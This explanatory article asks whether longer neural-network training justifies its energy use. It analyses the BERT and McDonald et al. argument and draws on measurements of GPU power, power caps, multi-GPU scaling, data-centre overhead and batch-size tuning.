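# Is longer neural-network training worth its energy? How energy scales with training time and what small accuracy gains cost

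## The claim, and the terms it uses

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, until the model does a task well. This takes hours, days or months on specialised chips that draw electricity the whole time. Developers decide when to stop, and a longer run usually gives a more accurate model. But each added hour tends to improve the model less than the hour before, while using about the same amount of electricity. At some point the extra accuracy may no longer justify the extra energy, and researchers disagree about where that point lies.

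A result in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the disagreement on a small scale. The paper presented a language model that Google researchers had trained in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mostly by guessing words that the researchers had hidden. Fine-tuning, a much shorter stage, then adapted it to a particular task. In an appendix, the researchers asked whether BERT "really need[s] such a large amount of pre-training" and concluded that it does. BERT-Base, the smaller of their two models, scored almost 1 percentage point higher on the MNLI task after 1 million training steps (updates of the parameters) than after 500,000. In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

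Four years later, McDonald, Li and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Northeastern University cited the same result in *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), a paper on ways to cut the electricity that language models use. They gave doubling BERT's training for about 1 point as an example of a common practice to avoid, greatly extending runs for marginal gains.

The two groups do not dispute the size of the accuracy gain. Devlin and colleagues were asking what it takes to reach high accuracy, and for that purpose a point counts however much energy it took. They did once weigh an improvement against the training it required. They noted that a model learns slightly more slowly by guessing hidden words than by predicting every word from left to right, and judged that the improvement far outweighed the added training. But they reported training in chips and days, never in energy, and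 McDonald and colleagues gave no energy figure for the extra 500,000 steps either. The energy used in the best-known example of a poor trade is therefore unknown.

### What training consists of, and how to count it

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the system makes a prediction for each example in a small set called a batch. It compares the predictions with the right answers, and the size of the mismatch is the loss. In the backward pass, it adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. One cycle is a training step. For language models, developers usually also track the loss on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on.

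An epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 1,000 examples and a batch of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps. BERT was trained with batches of 256 stretches of text, and Devlin and colleagues put its million steps at roughly 40 epochs. The number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues, 2025) reports image-recognition runs on about 1.28 million pictures, where an epoch took about 5,000 steps with a batch of 256 pictures and about 20 steps with the largest batch, 65,536. Over the same 100 epochs, a run with the smaller batch would update the parameters 256 times as often as a run with the larger one.

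Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so a model that gets 40 out of 50 right has an accuracy of 80%. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. BERT's gain of almost 1 percentage point on the MNLI benchmark means it got almost ten more sentence pairs right in every thousand.

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, in watts. Energy is average power multiplied by time. Its usual unit is the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is 1,000 watts for one hour. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity explained Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 0.2 kWh in five hours.

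Most training is done on graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. A GPU that draws a steady 250 watts, the default power limit for the V100 chips in McDonald and colleagues' main experiments, uses a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per GPU-hour. BERT was trained on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, and chip-hours and energy are calculated the same way. BERT-Base took four days on 16 TPUs, or 1,536 chip-hours.

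These quantities fit together in one identity:

energy = number of chips × average power per chip × time per step × number of steps

Multiplying the last two factors gives the run's wall-clock time, and multiplying all the factors except power gives the chip-hours. The processors, memory and cooling around the chips also use electricity, which can be included in the average power per chip.

### The argument of 2022

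McDonald and colleagues made their case in a single paragraph. Spelled out, it has three premises.

1. Average power is roughly constant during a training run, so cutting the training time by X percent cuts the energy by X percent.
2. The last part of a long run improves the model only slightly.
3. Where energy counts in judging a model, a long run for a marginal gain is counterproductive.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of energy if power is steady. A GPU that draws 250 watts uses 2.5 kWh in ten hours and 2 kWh in eight, so stopping two hours early cuts both time and energy by 20%. If the GPU drew less power in the last two hours than in the first eight, stopping early would save less than 20% of the energy. The premise is therefore a claim about how chips behave during a run, and McDonald and colleagues based it on power logs from their own training jobs.

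Premise 2 concerns the marginal gain, which is the improvement from the last stretch of training rather than the total improvement since the start. BERT's total improvement over a million steps was large, and its marginal gain over the last 500,000 was almost 1 point. Vijay Gadepally, one of the 2022 authors, has since given MIT News a more general form of the claim as a finding of his group. *Responding to the climate impact of generative AI* (Zewe, 2025) reports his claim that about half the electricity for training a model goes to the last 2 or 3 percentage points of accuracy. Gadepally added that 70% accuracy might be good enough for some uses, such as recommending products in an online shop. The article doesn't specify a model or task for the "half" figure, so it is better read as a statement of the premise than as support for it.

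The BERT comparison is rougher than either group's use of it suggests. McDonald and colleagues describe a 1% gain on a test set, but the original figure is "almost 1.0%" on the development set, the labelled examples that researchers consult while still building a model.

It is also unclear whether the 500,000-step model came from a finished run. Devlin and colleagues call it a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, which suggests that it came from the middle of the million-step run. They shrank the size of each parameter adjustment linearly as training went on, so a copy from the halfway mark is an unfinished model. A run planned to end at 500,000 steps might have closed part of the gap, and then the second half million steps would have added even less than a point.

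That second half of training probably also used more energy than "doubling" implies. To save time, the team trained on passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first 90% of the steps and 512 tokens for the rest. If the comparison followed that schedule, the second 500,000 steps processed 1.6 times as many tokens as the first 500,000, or about 62% of the total. Both corrections favour McDonald and colleagues' reading, though neither is certain.

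The verdict is in premise 3, and it is conditional. McDonald and colleagues allow that the additional training may make sense for certain applications or domains. They also call it "counterproductive" only when the evaluation includes energy. Someone who ranks models by accuracy alone, as Devlin and colleagues did in their appendix, can therefore accept premises 1 and 2 and keep training.

The conclusion needs more support, even for people who count energy. Suppose a hospital values each point of accuracy at 10,000 kWh and the last point takes 500 kWh. The hospital counts energy, and the longer run is still clearly worthwhile. Premise 3 holds only if energy matters enough, relative to accuracy, that the marginal gain is worth less than the energy it uses, and the 2022 paper does not give that weight. This is the weakest step in the argument, and better power measurements would not fix it.

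### Three meanings of "longer training"

"Longer training" can mean more steps, more wall-clock hours, or more GPU-hours. These often increase together, so people use the phrase loosely, but each can increase without the others, and they affect energy and accuracy differently.

In the BERT case, longer training means more steps. The run continues on the same chips with the same settings, so the parameters receive further updates and the model may improve. If the power is steady and every step takes equally long, doubling the steps doubles the hours, the chip-hours and the energy. The 2022 argument is about this kind of extension.

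A run can also take more hours for the same steps, for example under a power cap, which limits how much power a GPU may draw. A tight cap usually slows the GPU down. McDonald and colleagues point out that two networks with the same structure, starting values and batches, trained for the same number of batches under different caps, end up with identical parameters, so the extra hours do not improve accuracy. The slower run may well use less energy, because power can fall by a larger factor than the time grows, and the same paper recommends capping for this reason. Premise 1 applies to stopping a given run sooner, with the hardware and its settings unchanged. It does not mean that more hours always use more energy, a reading contradicted a few pages earlier in the paper that proposed it.

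GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. Eight GPUs running for ten hours and sixteen running for five both use 80 GPU-hours, and if the chips draw the same power in both runs, the energy is the same. BERT-Base and BERT-Large both trained for four days, but BERT-Large, the bigger model, ran on 64 chips and BERT-Base on 16, so BERT-Large used four times as many chip-hours (6,144 against 1,536).

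Published figures for "training time" use both senses, often without indicating which. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the MLPerf Training benchmark measures the wall-clock time a system needs to train a model to a set quality, such as 75.9% accuracy on a standard image-recognition task. Adding chips can shorten this time. *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a Microsoft catalogue page for one of Meta's language models, defines training time as total GPU time and gives 39.3 million GPU-hours for the models it covers, which would be nearly 4,500 years on a single chip. Adding chips does not lower total GPU time, and raises it if the chips spend part of their time waiting for one another.

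### What would settle each premise

Premise 1 is the easiest to check because it can be tested with power meters. Huber and colleagues found that energy rose roughly in line with GPU-hours, as one would expect if the premise holds. How well it holds across models and hardware, and how far power caps or added chips weaken the link between time and energy, are separate questions. An exception in one setting need not make the premise false in another.

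Testing premise 2 requires runs that differ only in length. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a direct check for BERT, in which the model was retrained 25 times and training for 1 million steps was also compared with training for 2 million. One model on one language test can't support a general claim, so we also need to know what doubling has done elsewhere and whether there is a reason for the gains to shrink. If there is, a developer can roughly predict the gain from the next doubling before running it.

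No experiment of this sort can decide premise 3, because it depends on how much a point of accuracy is worth to the model's users and how many times they will use it. The number of uses matters because developers train a model once and may then run it for years. Premise 3 also depends on the alternatives, since a long run that looks reasonable on its own may look wasteful if using the same energy for a larger model or more data would have brought a bigger improvement.

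To apply this argument to a real system, we need to know how much energy training used and how much of that went into its last part. For most commercial models, only the developer has those figures, so how far outsiders can apply the argument depends on what developers choose to publish.

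## Why energy rises in step with training time

The first premise of the 2022 argument holds only if power draw stays constant while a network trains, and it may not.

Power varies from moment to moment, so write P(t) for the power that a group of chips draws at time t. The energy they use over a run of length T is the integral of power over time. To picture it, divide the run into very short intervals, multiply the power in each interval by its length, and add up the results:

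E = ∫ P(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Average power, written P̄, is this energy divided by the length of the run. Rearranging gives

E = P̄ × T

This equation holds however much the power varies, because it follows from the definition of an average. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, logged the power of training jobs ten times a second and multiplied average kilowatts by hours to get the energy. They noted that integrating the logged power over time gives the same result.

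But energy is proportional to training time only if average power is the same in a long run as in a short one. For premise 1 to hold, the last part of a run must therefore draw as much power as the rest.

### Why power stays level

There is a good reason to expect this: every training step does the same amount of work. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, models the energy of one step as

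energy per step = (energy per operation × operations) + (energy per byte × bytes moved) + a fixed overhead

The model estimates the number of operations from the network's depth and width and the length of the text it processes. It uses the same quantities, plus the batch size, to estimate the bytes moved to and from memory. Developers usually set all of these before the run starts and don't change them during it.

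The formula doesn't depend on how good the network has become. Multiplying two matrices takes the same number of operations whether their numbers are random or trained. A step near the end of a run may barely lower the loss, but it uses about as much energy as an early step that lowers it a lot.

Power varies within each training step. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of each GPU every 100 milliseconds in 1,788 fine-tuning runs. The forward pass produces a short burst of high power. The backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more, partly because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications in the backward pass and only one in the forward pass. When many GPUs train together, power also drops while they exchange results. This pattern repeats with every step, so average power over many steps stays nearly the same throughout the run.

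Engineers who simulate how data centres affect the power grid build this repetition into their models. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) attributes the regular rise and fall in power to the repeated processing of batches. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) assumes that the cycle's average rate is fixed within a run but varies between runs with the model, batch size and hardware. Both are modelling assumptions, so they show what specialists expect of a training run but do not independently test premise 1.

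Hardware limits also help keep a GPU's power draw steady. Wang and colleagues found that bigger models, bigger batches and longer texts raise a GPU's power only until it nears its hardware maximum. Past that point, extra work mostly makes the job take longer.

Adding steps on an unchanged set-up is therefore the simplest case. It changes only the last factor in the previous section's identity (chips × average power per chip × time per step × steps), whereas a power cap or a larger number of GPUs changes several at once. The data have to stay the same as well as the machines. The last tenth of BERT's steps used longer passages, which changed the computation, so the rule that energy rises in proportion to steps does not apply across the switch.

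### Costs that do not grow with the run

A run also includes work that happens only once. The computers have to load the program, prepare the data and place the model in memory before the first step, and developers usually test the finished model at the end. If E₀ is the energy for this one-off work, e the energy per step and N the number of steps, then

E = E₀ + e × N

Energy plotted against training steps is a straight line that starts above zero because of the one-off work, so energy rises nearly in proportion to steps. If the one-off work makes up a share s of a run's energy, doubling the steps multiplies the energy by 2 − s. If that share is 10%, doubling the steps uses 1.9 times the energy, and halving them saves 45%.

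Fixed start-up time can take up a large share of a short run. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) plotted the power of eight servers that trained an image classifier in about four minutes. Each server drew about 2.5 kilowatts (kW) during start-up, which lasted roughly a minute, and then a steady 5.8 kW while training. Start-up therefore took about a quarter of the time and perhaps an eighth of the energy. Vercellino and colleagues saw about three minutes of start-up in every run when they fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. Their quickest runs averaged 30 minutes, so start-up took about a tenth of the time.

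In long runs, the fixed share of energy becomes very small. Even a full hour of start-up would be less than 0.05% of a 90-day run. Energy for repeated testing during training, however, grows with the length of the run. The Llama 2 benchmark tests the model every 48 steps, so the energy for those tests belongs in the energy per step, and only a final test belongs in E₀.

In *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*, Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024) estimated the fixed time and energy of a run from the runs that did the least computation. For their GPU servers they give 656 seconds and 27.2 kilojoules. These figures cannot both be right, because they imply an average of 41 watts and the servers drew at least 374 watts when idle. The energy model they fitted to their data includes a fixed 272 kilojoules per GPU run. Over 656 seconds that is a plausible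 415 watts, so 27.2 kilojoules probably has a misplaced decimal point. Either amount is under a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, and it mattered in their study only because many of their networks were tiny.

### What the measurements found

The most direct evidence for premise 1 comes from McDonald and colleagues, whose computing cluster automatically recorded the power of every GPU assigned to a job every 100 milliseconds. They averaged the readings over one-minute intervals and found that power was roughly constant from start to finish. When they plotted four jobs that differed only in their power cap, each curve was flat at its own level.

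This test tracks power through a single run, which is what we need to estimate how much energy stopping earlier would save. The researchers say they saw the same pattern while training different models, but they published curves for only four jobs and judged power to be "roughly constant" by eye.

Huber and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on 1 to 256 GPUs, and FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model, on 4 to 256. They read power once a second and added up the energy used by the GPUs, the CPUs and, where they could measure it, the memory. They ran each ResNet50 experiment five times. FourCastNet needs far more computation, so they ran most of its experiments once and repeated one set-up three times to see how much the results varied. Those repeated runs averaged 280 ± 10 GPU-hours and 52 ± 2 kWh.

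Energy rose roughly linearly with GPU-hours for both models. In one group of experiments, ResNet50 was trained on more images with proportionally more GPUs. Energy rose in proportion to the number of images, at about 0.0235 watt-hours per image in the training set over the whole run.

These results support premise 1 only indirectly, because Huber and colleagues varied the number of GPUs, the batch size and the amount of data, but never ran one set-up for longer. The differences in GPU-hours came partly from GPUs working less efficiently in large groups. Energy per GPU-hour stayed within a fairly narrow band despite these changes, so it would be surprising if it drifted much while the set-up stayed the same.

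Tripp and colleagues came closer to varying only the number of steps. Their dataset, BUTTER-E, holds 63,527 training runs of fully connected networks, a simple type in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Each run had a server to itself, and a built-in meter recorded the server's total power once a minute, including power that the GPU's own sensor would miss. The researchers analyzed about 40,200 runs after discarding those with missing readings or implausible durations.

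In one study, the energy used in an epoch rose linearly with the number of examples in it. The researchers kept the batch size at 256, so more examples meant more steps of the same kind. They had already subtracted their estimate of the fixed energy use, so these figures exclude it. They also built a model in which a run uses a fixed amount of energy plus a set amount per epoch. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.74% for GPU runs and 20.2% for CPU runs.

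The main weakness of BUTTER-E is its small scale. Its networks ranged from 32 parameters to about 34 million and trained on at most two GPUs. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured a larger model in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They logged GPU power several times a second while pretraining OLMo 2 7B, an openly published language model with 7 billion parameters. Each GPU averaged over 600 watts, more than 85% of its maximum, whenever the model was training. Power fell to about 100 watts each time the system paused to save a copy of the model, but pauses at regular intervals lower the average about equally throughout a run. The published curve covers only the early part of the run on one server, so it cannot rule out a slow drift in power over weeks.

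### One straight line for each set-up

The slope of the line is the energy used per GPU-hour, which equals the average power per GPU, so 0.3 kWh per GPU-hour means 300 watts. Huber and colleagues found about 0.27 to 0.31 kWh per GPU-hour for ResNet50 and 0.18 to 0.23 for FourCastNet, both on Nvidia's A100 chips. So an hour on the same chip can use over 50% more energy for one model than for another. On the H100, the A100's successor, FourCastNet used 0.26 to 0.28 kWh per GPU-hour.

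The slope of energy against training time depends on how heavily the job uses the GPU. Huber and colleagues found that GPUs drew more power when they processed more examples per hour. On the A100s, power regularly fell to a low baseline during training, and the researchers suspect that the GPUs were waiting for data. FourCastNet trains on weather data that come in very large pieces, which may explain its lower slope.

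A low slope is not a sign of efficiency, however, because slower hardware can need more hours. Huber and colleagues trained FourCastNet on four H100s in 421 GPU-hours, using 116 kWh. The same training on four A100s took 560 GPU-hours and 121 kWh. The H100s used about 4% less energy in total, because they used more energy per hour but needed fewer hours. Comparing the runs by GPU-hours alone would overstate that saving as a quarter.

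Newkirk and colleagues' data show the same thing on a single server. The server drew 4.6 kW on average when training an image classifier with small batches, and 5.76 kW with batches eight times as large. But the small-batch run used four times the energy because it lasted almost 27 hours, compared with a little over 5 for the large-batch run.

The slope also depends on which equipment the energy figure includes. When Huber and colleagues trained ResNet50 on one GPU, the server's CPUs stayed fully available to it and used 18.9 kWh, more than the GPU's 17.6 kWh. With four GPUs sharing the same CPUs, the CPUs used only 6.7 kWh because the run was much shorter. A figure for the GPU alone would leave out the CPUs' energy. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, estimated the energy of the whole data centre for Olmo 3, a later family of open language models. Dividing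 their energy totals by their GPU-hours gives slopes several times as steep as those of Huber and colleagues.

| Training job | Chip | Equipment counted | kWh per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet (Huber and colleagues) | A100 | GPUs, CPUs, memory | 0.18–0.23 |
| ResNet50 (Huber and colleagues) | A100 | GPUs, CPUs, memory | 0.27–0.31 |
| FourCastNet (Huber and colleagues) | H100 | GPUs, CPUs | 0.26–0.28 |
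| Image classifier, small batches (Newkirk and colleagues) | H100 | Whole server | 0.58 |
| Llama 13B (Newkirk and colleagues) | H100 | Whole server | 0.97 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base model (Morrison and colleagues, 2026) | H100 | Whole data centre (estimate) | 1.35 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct, later training stages (Morrison and colleagues, 2026) | H100 | Whole data centre (estimate) | 0.79 |

The last two rows come from the same project and the same type of chip, but their slopes differ by 70%. After building the base model, the developers trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. The GPUs that updated the parameters spent about three quarters of their time waiting for answers and drew only 130 to 220 watts. A slope measured in one stage of training therefore can't be assumed to hold in the next.

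Manufacturers' power ratings give poor estimates of training energy. Newkirk and colleagues compared measured energy with estimates that multiplied training time by the rated maximum power. The estimates were off by 37% on average when they used the server's rating of 10.2 kW, and by 27% when they used the ratings of the GPUs alone. Even the most demanding job drew an average of only 76% of the server's rated power.

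Energy use can be estimated from the measured slope. For example, 8 GPUs running for 100 hours at 0.3 kWh per GPU-hour use 8 × 100 × 0.3 = 240 kWh. Doubling the number of steps on the same machine takes another 100 hours and adds another 240 kWh, whatever the effect on the model's accuracy. If 5 kWh of the original 240 went to one-off work, the extension would add 235 kWh.

### What the building adds

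The computers are not the only equipment that uses electricity. Cooling systems remove the heat they produce, and some power is lost on its way to them through transformers and backup supplies. Data-centre operators measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = (energy for the building + energy for the computing equipment) ÷ energy for the computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. McDonald and colleagues cite a worldwide average of 1.59, at which overhead accounts for nearly 40% of the total energy. Multiplying the energy used by a training run's computing equipment by the PUE gives an estimate of the run's full energy.

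The multiplier changes with the weather. At McDonald and colleagues' data centre in 2020, PUE averaged 1.05 in January and 1.49 in July, when cooling took much more energy. It also varied within a day, peaking at 1.63 in the early afternoon of 27 July and falling below 1.5 around midnight. The average difference between the best and worst hours of a day was over 20% in June and under 1% in February.

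For the illustrative run, overhead raises the 240 kWh used for computing to 252 kWh in January and 358 kWh in July. Doubling the steps doubles the total if conditions stay the same, so energy still rises in proportion to training time. But a run that continues from spring into summer will use more energy for its later steps than for its earlier ones, even if the chips draw the same power.

PUE varies much less in other data centres. Morrison, Na and colleagues trained most of their models in a data centre with a PUE between 1.1 and 1.2, depending on how busy it was, and assumed 1.2 throughout.

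These multipliers can count some equipment twice if the starting figure already includes it. The 2026 study of Olmo 3 started from the power of the GPUs alone, multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and the network, then multiplied by a PUE of 1.2, for a combined factor of about 2.09. Applying that factor to Huber and colleagues' 0.3 kWh per GPU-hour would count the CPUs and memory twice. Multiplying that figure by a PUE alone is better, though the result still leaves out the network and the servers' fans.

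The same multiplication gives very large numbers at the scale of commercial models. Newkirk and colleagues considered a hypothetical 90-day training run on 20,000 H100s, with each eight-GPU server drawing 7.3 kW. After allowing for a PUE of 1.1 and further power-conversion losses, they estimated that the run would use about 49 million kWh. At that rate, each extra day of training would add roughly 540,000 kWh.

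## When a longer run does not use proportionally more energy

Energy use rises in proportion to training time when developers keep the same set-up. If they cap power, use more GPUs, switch to a newer chip or change the batch size, time and energy can change by different amounts or even in opposite directions.

### Power caps

A GPU stays under a power cap by lowering its clock speed, the rate at which its circuits perform operations, so it runs more slowly. McDonald and colleagues trained BERT on 2 to more than 400 V100s, with caps of 100, 150 and 200 watts, and compared each run with one at the default 250 watts. With the 150-watt cap, the runs took 6.8% longer on average and used 13.7% less energy.

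Energy is average power times time, so these two figures imply that average power fell by about 19% (0.863 ÷ 1.068 ≈ 0.81), while the cap fell by 40%. This suggests that the uncapped V100s were drawing well under 250 watts on average, probably no more than about 185.

The other two caps worked less well. Runs at 200 watts took almost the same time as at 250 but saved less energy than at 150, and runs at 100 watts took 31.4% longer.

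Near a chip's maximum power, extra watts add little speed, partly because of voltage. *Dynamic power* is the power a chip uses to switch its circuits on and off. According to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), it is roughly proportional to voltage² × clock speed, and a slower clock can run at a lower voltage. If voltage fell by the same percentage as clock speed, a 10% slower clock would cut dynamic power by about 27%. Real chips save less, but the last 10% of speed still takes much more than 10% of the power.

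The other reason is that extra power speeds up mainly the arithmetic, which is only part of the work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Some training operations are limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, others by how fast data arrive from memory or from other GPUs. On the GB200, memory was as fast at 1,000 watts as at the maximum of 1,200.

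Meta's engineers simulated large pretraining jobs and projected that a GPU would lose 5% of its speed if limited to 1,000 watts and 12% if limited to 900 watts. If the GPUs draw as much power as their limits allow, the same job would take about 5% longer and use 12% less energy at 1,000 watts, and take about 14% longer and use 15% less energy at 900 watts.

Meta used the lower limits to fit more GPUs into the site's fixed supply of 150 megawatts, not to cut its electricity use. Its engineers projected that a limit of 1,000 watts per GPU would let the whole site do 9% more computing. Each unit of training takes less energy, but the site's total consumption stays about the same.

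Power caps also save energy on more recent language models, but by varying amounts. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 half-hour training runs on 8 to 32 H200 GPUs, with caps from 200 to 700 watts. For each job, the paper divides the percentage fall in power by the percentage fall in speed and averages the result over the caps. A result above 1 means that power fell more than speed, so each token took less energy. The job averages ranged from 1.10 to 2.67.

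The lowest scores came from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token (median 1.27). Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had a median of 2.10 in fine-tuning. At those medians, a cap that cut power by 20% would make the dense job take about 19% longer and use 5% less energy, while the mixture-of-experts job would take about 11% longer and use 12% less. Colangelo and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the H200 responds to a cap. It slows the arithmetic units but leaves the memory clock almost unchanged, so jobs that depend heavily on memory lose less speed.

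A cap can also be too low. Chips draw some power however slowly they work, and a slower run draws it for longer. For a job limited by arithmetic, time is inversely proportional to clock speed, which gives

energy for a fixed job ≈ a × (baseline power ÷ clock speed) + b × voltage²

where a and b are constants. Slowing the clock shrinks the voltage term until the voltage can go no lower, while the baseline term keeps growing. Energy therefore has a minimum, and a cap below it wastes energy.

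The power cap that minimizes energy use depends on the chip and the job. McDonald and colleagues found larger savings on the A100 than on the V100, but the T4, a low-power chip, did best at its default 70 watts. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that an H200 running an image model slowed sharply at 200 watts. The clearest example of a cap raising energy use comes from inference. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a language model answering one request at a time ran as fast at 400 watts as at 600. At 300 watts, it was 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400.

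These training savings count only the energy used by the GPUs. The rest of the server runs for longer under a power cap, usually without drawing less power. Suppose V100s average 180 watts without a cap and the other equipment draws another 100 watts per GPU. The 13.7% saving on the GPUs would then be about 6% for the whole server.

All these comparisons are between runs with different caps, so they do not contradict premise 1, which concerns one set-up. However, energy can stop being proportional to training time within a single run if operators change the cap partway through. Colangelo and colleagues studied caps as a way for data centres to cut their power for a few hours when the grid is short of supply. Meta's software already lowers GPUs' power limits automatically when the equipment supplying a group of racks reaches 97% of its capacity, and restores them later. Each hour under a lower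 limit uses less energy and completes fewer steps.

### More GPUs

Adding GPUs shortens a training run but usually increases its energy use. When Huber and colleagues trained the weather model FourCastNet on 64 A100s instead of 16, training time fell from 41 to 16 hours, but energy use rose from 136 to 195 kWh. The total batch size was 64 in both runs, and the forecast error stayed about the same.

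Using 64 GPUs instead of 16 made the run only 2.5 times as fast. Each step processes 64 weather samples, so each GPU handles four samples when there are 16 GPUs and one when there are 64. The GPUs must then combine their proposed parameter changes before the next step. Splitting the batch across more GPUs reduces the computation on each one, but does not reduce this exchange proportionally.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose part of the run divides perfectly among the GPUs and the rest takes the same time however many there are:

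time = (divisible work ÷ number of GPUs) + fixed time

The two FourCastNet runs fit this model with about 8 hours of fixed time, which is a fifth of the 16-GPU run and half of the 64-GPU run. Two runs aren't enough to test the model, and some of those hours may be spent loading data rather than communicating, but the growing share of fixed time shows why each extra GPU helps less.

Because waiting GPUs draw less power than busy ones, energy per GPU-hour fell from about 0.21 kWh to 0.19. GPU-hours rose by 59%, from 651 to 1,034, while energy rose by 43%. GPU-hours therefore overstate the increase in energy here, but they are a much better guide to it than wall-clock time.

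The increase is much smaller for other jobs. ResNet50's GPU energy rose only from 17.6 kWh on 1 GPU to 20.3 kWh on 256, because the GPUs compute for long enough between data exchanges. Zoubeirou a Mayaki found that going from one GPU to several raised total energy in every fine-tuning set-up tested. The study also found that a single GPU used the least energy for small and medium-sized models, but was the slowest choice.

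An exception occurs when the extra GPUs share equipment that would be running anyway, as in the ResNet50 runs, which used the same CPUs with one GPU or four. Based on figures from Huber and colleagues, total energy in those runs fell from roughly 39 kWh with one GPU to 25 kWh with four.

### Newer chips

Replacing the chips changes both speed and power, as the comparison of four H100s with four A100s showed. Huber and colleagues repeated that comparison with more GPUs, using the same number of GPUs and the same batch size for both FourCastNet runs in each pair.

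| GPUs | Total batch size | A100 hours | H100 hours | A100 energy (kWh) | H100 energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 139.9 | 105.3 | 120.7 | 115.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 144.9 | 145.3 |
| 32 | 32 | 28.4 | 20.7 | 175.7 | 174.3 |

In all three pairs the H100s finished 25% to 30% sooner, but their energy use was within 5% of the A100s'. The H100s' 4% energy advantage with four GPUs may not be real, because the researchers could not measure memory power on the H100 servers. The H100 totals therefore omit memory energy, which accounts for up to a few per cent of the A100 totals.

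The table also shows energy lost to communication between GPUs. Going from 4 GPUs to 16 with the same total batch size raised energy use by about 20% on the A100s and 26% on the H100s.

A newer chip can save a lot of energy on other work. Ardestani and colleagues estimated that GB200s limited to 960 watts would do 1.9 times as much training as H100s in the same 150-megawatt site. At that rate, a fixed job would need about half the energy. This is a planning estimate for a different kind of model, so it does not conflict with the FourCastNet result. Neither figure can be worked out from the time saved alone, because energy depends on how much work a chip does per watt.

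### Batch size and the energy to reach a target

Batch size is harder to analyze because it can change how many steps a model needs. The comparison that matters is between runs that reach the same accuracy. You, Chung and Chowdhury (2023), in *Zeus*, call the time a run takes to reach a chosen accuracy its time-to-accuracy, and the energy it uses by then its energy-to-accuracy:

energy-to-accuracy = time-to-accuracy × average power

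Both factors on the right depend on the batch size and the power limit. Time-to-accuracy is the number of epochs needed divided by the number of epochs completed per second. Within time-to-accuracy, a power cap changes only the speed, while the batch size also changes the number of epochs needed. Very small batches give noisy updates, and very large ones can need more epochs or never reach the target accuracy.

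The researchers trained DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition model, on a V100 with many combinations of batch size and power limit, and plotted the energy each used against its training time. On this graph, runs with the same average power lie on a straight line through zero, and the slope of the line is the power. The DeepSpeech2 runs fell between a line for 90 watts, close to the chip's idle draw of 70 watts, and a line for 210 watts. A ten-hour run could therefore use anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1 kWh, depending on its batch size and power limit.

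Training was fastest with a batch of 48 examples at the full 250 watts. A batch of 32 at 100 watts used the least energy. Among the settings between these two, a developer could save energy only by accepting a longer run. The usual setting, a batch of 192 at 250 watts, took more time and energy than necessary.

Zeus, the software that the paper presents, looks for a good setting automatically. A user chooses a weight η between 0 and 1, and the software minimizes

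cost = η × energy-to-accuracy + (1 − η) × maximum power × time-to-accuracy

When η is 1, only energy counts, and when it is 0, only time counts. Multiplying time by the maximum power, a constant, converts it to units of energy. For each batch size, Zeus tries every power limit during the first epoch and keeps the best. Five seconds at each limit were enough for stable readings, which is further evidence that average power over a few seconds stays level while the set-up is fixed.

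Jie You and colleagues tested six models for speech, language, images and recommendations. With η at 0.5, Zeus cut energy-to-accuracy by 15.3% to 75.8% compared with the highest power limit and a default batch size. The default was the batch size in the model's original paper where possible, and otherwise the largest that reliably reached the target. In a separate search through the settings, changing only the power limit saved 3.0% to 31.5%, and changing only the batch size saved 3.4% to 65.0%.

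The largest savings are due as much to poor defaults as to Zeus. The accuracy targets were also modest. ResNet-50 had to reach only 65% on its image task, well below the 75.9% in the MLPerf benchmark, and DeepSpeech2 could get 40% of words wrong. The best batch size for reaching a modest target may not be the best for gaining the last few points of accuracy, so the percentage savings may not carry over to long runs.

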